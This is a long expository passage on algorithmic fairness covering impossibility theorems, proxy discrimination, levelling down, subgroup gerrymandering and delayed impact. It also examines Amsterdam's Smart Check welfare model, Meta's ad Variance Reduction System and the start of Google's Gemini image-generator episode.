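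A fairness constraint is sometimes unnecessary. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares methods on image data and finds that carefully tuned ordinary training often matches or beats methods designed for fairness. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to raise accuracy, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. Methods that penalize group differences showed a pronounced trade-off between the two.

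An average can also hide who is made worse off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examines eight methods on tabular data, such as loan or income records, and finds that gains for one group came with losses for another. A one-point change in overall accuracy may therefore combine a larger gain for some people with a larger loss for others.

All these figures are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, argue that the loss of accuracy can disappear when the outcomes are wrong. If past discrimination affected the labels, a constrained model may lose accuracy only because it stops reproducing that discrimination. They simulated a world in which the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome, and found that fairness and accuracy no longer conflicted there. Nobody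 can observe such a world in real data, so they approximated it for American mortgage records by altering the data according to a causal model. The result therefore depends on that model and on the judgement that the differences between groups are unjust. The argument is strong for a label such as a past manager's hiring decision but weaker for loan repayment, because a default harms the lender, and often the borrower, whatever caused it.

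## How a model can meet a fairness criterion and defeat its purpose

The invented lender's model had equal error rates in the two groups but unequal precision. This conflict follows from arithmetic, so no training method could have equalised both unless the model's predictions were nearly perfect.

### When criteria exclude each other

Suppose a group has $N$ members and a share $p$ of them, the base rate, would repay. The model approves all of these people except the false negatives, which makes $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ true positives, where FNR is the false negative rate. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of approvals that are correct, so each true positive comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives. Dividing the false positives by the $N(1-p)$ people who would not repay gives the false positive rate:

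$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Let precision (PPV) be 0.8 and the false negative rate (FNR) be 0.2 in both groups. Group A has a base rate of 0.5, so its false positive rate is $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8$, or 20%. Group B has a base rate of 0.2, so its false positive rate is $0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.8$, or 5%. To get equal precision, the lender would have to approve 10 of group A's 50 defaulters but only 4 of group B's 80, instead of the 16 it would approve at group A's false positive rate.

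In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this equation to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score for American defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made the score, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both were right. Among the 6,150 defendants whose records Chouldechova examined, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the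 black defendants who reoffended.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for models that return a probability instead of a yes or no. It considers three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who turn out negative.

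The reason these conditions clash fits in a few lines. Call the average score $y$ for positive people and $x$ for negative people. Calibration makes each group's overall average equal to its base rate, so

$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x, \quad\text{or}\quad x = p\,(1 - y + x)$$

If two groups have different values of $p$ but the same $x$ and $y$, the bracket must be zero. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, that means $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

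These theorems show that one decision-maker can't remove every disparity at once by changing predictions. They don't prove that fairness is impossible, though people sometimes read them that way. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, point out that a decision-maker controls only the predictions, while the base rates come from a long history involving many other people. Nor do the theorems imply that an algorithm is less fair than a judge, since the result of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to human decisions too. The theorems also take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption and lets people's behaviour respond to the classifier.

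Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the three conditions can nearly hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal, but a model may come close enough to be useful even when neither holds exactly. If group B's base rate in the example were 0.45 instead of 0.2, the difference in false positive rates would fall from 15 points to under 4. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on real datasets in which allowing a small tolerance left many models that approximately met criteria that conflict in theory. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) finds that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness, but that approximate fairness is possible if the model loses some predictive power, with a greater loss when base rates differ more.

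Which criterion to keep depends on what happens to people after the prediction, so the theorems alone can't determine the choice. Chouldechova considers a court that gives a longer sentence to everyone rated high risk. If that sentence is three years rather than one, and the false positive rates are 20% in one group and 5% in the other, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 0.3 years more in the first group. This is a strong reason to equalise false positive rates, but it would be much weaker if a high-risk rating led to help, such as a place on a support programme. Either choice leaves some other disparity in place, and somebody has to justify it to the people it disadvantages.

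### Parity through hair length

A model can also satisfy its chosen criterion and still make indefensible decisions. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies learning algorithms that use gender during training but return a model that doesn't take it as an input. Such a model is appealing because it seems to treat men and women alike and also gives them equal results.

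They simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women, and kept 30% for testing. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5. Past hiring depended on experience alone:

$$P(\text{hired}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,25.5 - 2.5\,\times\,\text{years}}}$$

An applicant with 9 years of work experience had about a 5% chance of being hired, and one with 12 years had about a 99% chance. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had not affected past hiring.

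An ordinary learner used experience and hired far more men. Lipton and colleagues then applied the constraint method of Zafar and colleagues to equalise the hiring rates. Any cut-off in years of experience favours men unless the company hires everyone or no one, so the constrained model also used hair length, which carries information about gender. It let long hair make up for missing experience. An invented rule of the same kind would hire anyone whose years of experience plus half their hair length in centimetres came to at least 15. A woman with 12 years of experience and 4 cm of hair would score 14 and be rejected, while a man with 6 years and 20 cm of hair would score 16 and be hired.

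In the simulation, women's hiring rate was 105% of men's, so the model was close to parity. But it rejected several women for having short hair, even though they had more than 12 years of experience and the company would have hired them under its old practice. It also hired several men with long hair whose experience would not have been enough.

Few companies would give a hiring model hair length as an input, so Lipton and colleagues also used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The inputs, which included country of origin and areas of interest, predicted gender only a little better than chance (an AUC of 0.59). Even so, 5 of the 43 applicants who lost their places under the constraint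 were women, all with other characteristics that resembled men's. Fazelpour and Lipton note that a model like this can favour applicants in subfields that already attract more women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalise women in machine learning, where there are fewer of them.

### Separate thresholds and the law

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose is to use group membership openly. They prove that, among all rules that select given shares of each group, the most accurate one has the form

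$$\text{select if } P(y = 1 \mid x, z) \ge t_z$$

where $z$ is the person's group and $t_z$ is that group's threshold. The reason is simple. Once the number of people to hire from each group is fixed, accuracy is highest when the company takes the likeliest candidates in each. A model that prefers a long-haired woman with less experience to a short-haired woman with more makes a worse choice within the same group. A rule that doesn't see gender can equal the accuracy of separate thresholds only by making the same decisions.

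In the simulation, a company that wanted to hire half of each group could take men with more than about 11 years of experience and women with more than about 5, so no woman would lose her place to a less experienced woman. The company could also add a condition that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place they would otherwise have had.

The advantage of separate thresholds varied between datasets. On the admissions data, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's without a constraint. The constraint method raised this ratio to 77.6% and could go no further, while separate thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy and nearly 100% with a further loss of less than one point of accuracy. On census income data, the constraint method left the ratio at 29%, slightly below the ordinary model's 31%, while separate thresholds reached 52.9% at the same accuracy. The theorem assumes that the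 true probabilities are known, but a developer with little data on one group has to estimate them, and errors in those estimates will put some people on the wrong side of the threshold.

Separate thresholds are legally difficult because a man with 8 years of experience would lose to a woman with 6 on the basis of his sex. American employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which includes decisions explicitly based on a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. Separate thresholds reduce the difference in results by treating the groups differently. Lipton and colleagues described the legal status of such methods as debated at the time.

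They doubt that hiding gender from the model solves the problem. If gender can be fully determined from the other inputs, a powerful enough model can infer it and apply separate thresholds to men and women. They see no reason why this should be less legally suspect than using gender directly, especially as disparate treatment also covers intentional discrimination through a proxy. A developer who must hide gender also has an incentive to add inputs that predict gender but are irrelevant to the job.

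### Levelling down

Separate thresholds preserve the order within each group, but someone still has to choose them. The most accurate way to close a gap between groups is usually to lower one group's threshold and raise the other's. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for cases where raising the threshold makes people worse off without helping anyone else.

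Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients than among white patients. With invented numbers, suppose that 100 people in each group will develop the disease:

| | Cases found, black patients | Cases found, white patients | Gap | Cases missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| Hospital flags more black patients | 75 | 90 | 15 | 35 |
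| Hospital also flags fewer white patients | 75 | 75 | 0 | 50 |

The first change finds 15 more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. The second closes the remaining gap by missing 15 more cancers among white patients. It helps no black patients and returns the total number of missed cancers to its original level. A developer who looks only at the gap would pick the last row.

The usual objective, which is to maximise accuracy subject to equality, also favours that row. Raising black patients' figure from 75 to 90 might require 300 more false alarms, because the remaining cases are hard to tell from healthy people. Missing 15 more white patients adds only 15 errors and may remove some false alarms. In general, changing the decisions the model is least sure about in both groups achieves equality with the smallest loss of accuracy.

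Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, after making small changes to the Fairlearn code. In each case, the gap between groups shrank partly because the better-off group's figures got worse. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the losses were unnecessary. Standard reports make that hard to check because they give the gap but not each group's figures. They also cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods lowered average recall (the true positive rate) for every group.

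Some philosophers defend equality for its own sake. For a strict egalitarian, the last row of the table is better than the second in at least one respect, because nobody is worse off than anybody else. An example that Mittelstadt and colleagues take from the philosophical literature shows the problem with valuing only equality. A lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. If only equality mattered, it would be better to let all three drown. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a milder case, in which a judge denies parole to everyone regardless of the facts. The judge satisfies parity between groups, but the prisoners still have a complaint, because each had a right to a proper hearing.

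A better defence of levelling down treats equality as a means to another goal. In 2004 Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Everybody was worse off for a time, but the measure put pressure on the state to extend the right. Levelling down can also be reasonable when one group holds an unfair share of something scarce. If a college has spent heavily on men's sport and can't afford the same for women, it has to cut some of the men's budget. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such arguments in principle but find that they rarely fit machine learning, where developers seldom state any further goal that worse performance for one group would serve. This seems right for the cancer model, since a missed tumour in a white patient puts no pressure on anyone if the report shows only that the gap has closed.

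Their repair is a minimum-rate constraint. It replaces the demand for equal harm with a ceiling on the harm $H_g$ to each group $g$:

$$\min_h \hat L(h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad H_g(h) \le c \;\text{ for every group } g$$

If the hospital requires the model to find at least 75% of cases in each group, the second row of the table meets the requirement. The hospital then has no reason to go on to the last row, because making white patients worse off doesn't help to meet it. Mittelstadt and colleagues set a minimum rate of favourable predictions on census income data and raised it step by step. Women's rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. These results are on the training data, so they show how the constraint works but don't test how well it holds for new people.

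Levelling up gives lower accuracy for the same degree of equality, and it takes more scans and staff to follow up the extra false alarms. Someone also has to choose the minimum detection rate. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, suggest using the process by which doctors and developers already agree on an acceptable rate for a whole population. They also point out that if a hospital has a fixed number of scans, an extra scan for a black patient means one fewer for a white patient. As long as one group has a higher detection rate, the hospital can move scans from it to the group with the lowest rate, so raising the lowest rate as far as possible makes the rates equal. Strict equality and levelling up then lead to the same allocation, and levelling down would mean leaving scans unused.

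### Gaps inside the groups

All of these remedies depend on a list of groups, and a model can treat every group on the list equally while treating a combination of them very badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a model that says "yes" only to black men and white women. With 100 people in each combination, its approvals are:

| | Men | Women | Both |
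|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can have equal approval rates across races and across genders yet reject every black woman and every white man. Real cases are less extreme, but they do occur. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up which found that common methods, including reweighting and post-processing, frequently met their constraints for broad groups but left substantial gaps at the intersections of those groups.

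Adding every combination to the list soon becomes impractical, since ten yes/no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. A developer also can't demand fairness for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider subgroups that a relatively simple rule can define from protected characteristics.

Even checking a finished model against so many subgroups is hard. Finding a subgroup with unusually many approvals amounts to predicting the model's approvals from race, gender and so on. Kearns and colleagues prove that this task is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the standard problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance on noisy data. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case, but ordinary learning methods often do well on it in practice, so they can also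 be used to audit models.

The remedy extends the game behind the reductions method. Nobody can list all the constraints, so the second player is now an auditor that searches for the subgroup with the largest violation. The learner then adds a penalty for that subgroup and trains again.

Kearns and colleagues tested the method on records of 1,994 American communities. The models used 122 facts about each community to predict whether it was among the 30% with the most violent crime. The auditor could use 18 of those facts, most of them related to race, to define subgroups. The method produced a range of models, from one with an error of about 12% and an unfairness of 0.025 to one with an error of about 21% and no unfairness that the auditor could find. Calling every community low-crime would give an error of about 30%, so removing the last of the measured unfairness halved the model's advantage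 over that baseline.

The unfairness figure looks small because it multiplies a subgroup's gap in false positive rates by the subgroup's share of the data. A value of 0.025 could mean a gap of 25 percentage points for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the records. This weighting helps prevent conclusions based on a handful of cases, but it gives small subgroups the least protection. The experiment also measured everything on the training records. In addition, an auditor using approximate methods may miss a violation.

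### Harm that arrives later

Fairness criteria compare decisions at the moment a model makes them. A loan, however, changes the borrower's position afterwards. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what happens to the credit scores of a disadvantaged group when a bank lends under a fairness constraint. In their model, a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default. If $\pi(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$, $\tau(x)$ the share of those people who get a loan, and $\Delta(x)$ the expected change for each borrower, the group's average score changes by

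$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

Here is an invented case. Repayment adds 50 points to a score and default takes away 100, so a loan helps on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it wants a chance above 80%. Of 100 people in the disadvantaged group, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the likeliest first:

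| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +7 | +10 |
| 40% | +8 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | −40 |
| 70% | −4 | −60 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends to 20% of the disadvantaged group. A moderate increase helps the group, but beyond 40% each additional loan does more harm than good on average. Suppose the bank would lend to 70% of a more advantaged group and must meet demographic parity. If the disadvantaged group is small, the bank loses little by raising that group's rate to almost 70%, and it gives many loans to people who will probably default. The approval rates are then equal, but the group the constraint was meant to protect ends up with lower scores than before.

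Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and equal true positive rates can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the groups' sizes and scores. Neither criterion is always safer, and equal true positive rates can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if its true positive rate was already the higher of the two. Replacing the strict constraint with a penalty gives broadly the same results. In their model, a bank without a constraint never lowers the group's average score as long as it is more cautious than its borrowers' interests require, as in the example.

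The result depends a good deal on the model's assumptions. The model covers one round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless, although a refused applicant may lose a house or a business. The initial analysis also assumes that the bank judges applicants correctly. If the bank underestimates how often a group repays, it already lends that group too little, and a fairness constraint is more likely to help. This could be the more realistic case where past discrimination has distorted credit scores.

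The most direct remedy is to include the delayed effect in the objective. Liu and colleagues propose maximising $\Delta\mu$ for the disadvantaged group while limiting the profit the bank gives up. With a limit of just over 10 units, the bank in the example would lend to 40% of the group, for a gain of 8 points. The bank would lose its profit on that group, and approval rates would still be unequal. The method also requires a reliable forecast of how a loan would affect each borrower, which is harder to get than a count of approvals.

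Later methods try to learn this from experience. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) uses records of how people fared after an earlier model's decisions to limit the harm a new model may cause. The limit has the same form as the safety test in Seldonian algorithms. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that reweight observed outcomes to estimate the effect of a different policy, then use the estimate in further training. These methods require waiting for outcomes, some of which never appear. For example, a bank that has always refused people with a 40% chance of repayment has no records of how a loan would affect them.

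## Deployed systems adjusted for fairness

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and stored datasets, but the city of Amsterdam, Meta and Google each adjusted a system for fairness and then used it on the public. All three left enough of a record to compare the aim with the result.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It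 had good reason to be careful because of a national scandal over childcare benefits, which led the government to resign in 2021. The government had used an algorithm to profile parents, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud.

Smart Check came from the same family of models as the readable one that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applicants who scored above 0.56 were referred to the investigators.

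Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. If staff had wrongly labelled foreigners more often, the model would learn to do the same. The mix of cases was also unusual, with more than half labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

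The city's fairness criterion was that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all people in each group. It reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, so groups should bear that burden equally. It decided against equalising the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who turn out to need no investigation, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

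The first model failed the city's test:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (the city's criterion) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

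By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. When the city ran it in May 2022, it was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

The city's criterion is more lenient than it looks. If $p$ is the share of a group that does need investigation, then

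$$\frac{\text{FP}}{\text{everyone in the group}} = \text{FPR} \times (1-p)$$

The rates in the table imply that $p$ was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants in this data. Reducing the non-Dutch share to 13.70% would satisfy the criterion, but the false positive rate, the share of correct applications flagged for investigation, would still be 34% for non-Dutch applicants, against 26% for Dutch applicants.

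### Reweighting and the pilot

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality, giving investigation-worthy cases more weight if the person was Western and less if not. This gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags on the test data. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Reweighting substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants under the first model, and reweighting substantially increased that difference too. The city told the journalists that it had never checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned in writing that balancing the data by nationality would not guarantee fairness for, say, women with a migration background.

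In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*.) An employee checked each flag before a full investigation began. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at identifying those who warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project.

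A badly set cut-off probably explains the rise in investigations. Suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of real applicants need investigation, and the two sets are otherwise alike. The odds behind a score of 0.56 then shrink to

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

which is a probability of about 9%. To select people with a real probability of 56%, the city would have had to raise the cut-off to about 0.94. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so these numbers are rough, but Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

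The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city had corrected for nationality and measured the reversal with its own criterion, so this wasn't an omitted goal. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data, as with the lender whose applicants changed in a recession. The reweighting may also have corrected for a pattern in old investigations that hardly existed among new applicants. Chance could account for some of the reversal. With 800 men and 800 women, a difference between wrongly flagging 10% of men and 12.2% of women would be within the range of chance, but a difference between 30% and 36.6% would not. Nobody has established which explanation is right. Lighthouse Reports worked from totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

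### Does fixing one criterion always worsen another?

The impossibility results show that certain fairness criteria cannot all be met exactly at once, but they do not rule out improving on several of them together. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the mathematics when it compares the city's problem to whack-a-mole and concludes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

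The first model's own figures can illustrate this. Take 1,000 applicants from each group, and suppose a better model wrongly flags fewer of them while still finding everyone the old one found. The gaps between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants, in percentage points, would be:

| Measure | First model | 40 fewer wrongful flags, all non-Dutch | 60 fewer non-Dutch, 50 fewer Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 14.5 | 17.5 |
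| The city's criterion | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 11.7 | 4.6 |

With 40 fewer wrongful flags, the model meets the city's criterion and three of the four gaps shrink, but the fourth nearly doubles. This resembles what happened in Amsterdam. In the last column, all four gaps shrink. Better features or more reliable labels might produce such a model, but reweighting alone usually doesn't, because it moves mistakes around more than it removes them.

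Some objections to Smart Check applied whatever formula the city chose. The Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables but still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that running an algorithm on everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equalizing error rates across groups would not have resolved that objection. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits and had not applied.

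After the pilot ended, screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, regards returning to caseworkers as a decision in its own right. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot did not support that claim.

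### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta, the owner of Facebook, negotiated its fairness criterion with the American government, whereas Amsterdam chose its own. In June 2022 the government sued Meta, alleging that the algorithms that decide which users see a housing ad relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The department told the court that the settlement was not an admission of the allegations (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022).

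"Variance" here has a special meaning. For each group $g$, let $e_g$ be its share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that the eligible users saw in the past 30 days. Let $d_g$ be its share of the times this particular ad appeared on a screen, which advertisers call impressions. The variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but an ad gets 40% of its impressions from men and 60% from women, $V$ is 0.1. One impression in ten would have to move from women to men to match the target.

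The settlement required a low variance for only a set share of ads. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in three steps. By the end of 2023, among housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the variance by sex had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of ads and at most 5% for 84.5%. The variance by estimated race had to be at most 10% for 81.0% of ads and at most 5% for 61.0%.

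Meta enforces this through the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Each competing ad gets a total value:

$$\text{value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated chance of a click or other action} + \text{quality score}$$

The ad with the highest value appears. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 2, an estimated chance of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02. Its value is 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12, so it loses to a rival ad with a value of 0.13. The Variance Reduction System applies a multiplier to the bid. A multiplier of 1.2 raises the housing ad's value to 0.14, and it wins. The system keeps measuring the variance while a campaign runs, and a trained model determines whether to adjust the bid up or down for each potential viewer.

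That model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or sex, and learns which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. Meta estimates race only for groups of viewers, from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to protect privacy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used race and sex directly. Lipton and colleagues had the same doubt about hiring models that work out gender from other inputs.

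Meta launched the system for housing ads in January 2023 and later extended it voluntarily to ads for jobs and credit. Austin (2023), writing for Meta in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, reported that an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, had confirmed that the system met the targets. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the government's consent. Guidehouse only recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied, and it received no information about costs.

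### What the settlement's metric allows

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported the first independent test in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They began by considering what a company could do while still meeting the targets.

The metric counts impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, both sexes have 100 impressions and the variance from an even target is zero. The target also depends on past delivery. If men and women are equally numerous but men received 60% of all ad impressions last month, a housing ad meets the target when 60% of its impressions go to men.

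The targets also count every ad equally, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect of this from a sample of about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions. The target for race lets 19% of ads miss the 10% limit, so a company could let the 19% with the most impressions miss it. In the sample, those ads accounted for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues have no evidence that Meta does this, but the compliance reports would not show it if Meta did. Impressions may also be distributed differently across housing ads.

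Levelling down is also possible, because the settlement does not stop the total number of impressions from falling. The government's lawsuit alleged discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets apply only to sex and estimated race. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the targets miss combinations of characteristics, the same weakness that Kearns and colleagues found in checking race and gender separately.

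### The experiments with real ads

Imana and colleagues then bought ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They ran each ad twice for 24 hours with a budget of $20, once with the Variance Reduction System and once without. They switched the system on by declaring that the ad was about housing. They used no real housing ads because running one undeclared would have broken Meta's rules. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They tested race and gender separately, with three audiences for each of the six ads, which made 36 pairs.

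The system reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by gender needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's target shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on. This weakens their evidence, because those ads were bound to look fairly close to the estimated target. The finding is still credible because ads for products as different as golf and hair products reached audiences with similar racial mixes once the system was running.

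However, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Because the budget was fixed, these figures largely measure the same effect. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared, which is levelling down. The paired ads ran on separate audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so other advertisers could account for some of the difference in any single pair, but they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern across 36 pairs. The experiments were small, and larger campaigns might behave differently.

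The voluntary extension had a much smaller effect. Without the system, 60 to 65% of the audience for the hair product ad was Black. That share fell to 43 or 44% when the researchers declared it a housing ad, but was still 55 to 60% when they declared it a job or credit ad. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but the result is consistent with the lack of an agreed target for jobs or credit.

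### A simpler alternative

To test whether a fix would have to raise costs, Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

Imana and colleagues don't present splitting the budget as a finished solution. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and the number of campaigns grows quickly as more characteristics are added. Meta would also have to split the budget itself, using its estimates of race, because it bars advertisers from targeting housing ads by gender or postcode. This would explicitly treat people differently by group, which raises the legal question Lipton and colleagues faced with separate thresholds.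 Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that a balanced audience has to be smaller. Imana and colleagues also suggest a constraint that would keep total impressions from falling below what the ad would have had without the system.

Meta doesn't appear to have answered the study by Imana and colleagues. In July 2026, Austin's announcement had no update after December 2023 and contained no reply to the study. Imana and colleagues corrected an error in their reach and cost figures for men, but the correction didn't change their conclusions.

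Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed no request to extend the settlement or end it early. Meta still had special rules for housing ads in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies. Those rules don't show whether the Variance Reduction System is still running or how strictly it is applied, and Meta no longer had to prove either to a court once oversight ended.

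### Google's Gemini image generator

Amsterdam and Meta each aimed for a numerical target. Google had a looser aim, that pictures of people should show a range of people. The problems arose because Google applied this aim too widely.

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to Gemini, its conversational app. Users soon noticed that it produced historically inaccurate pictures, showing racially diverse people in settings where they would not have been present (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The pictures went viral, and on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

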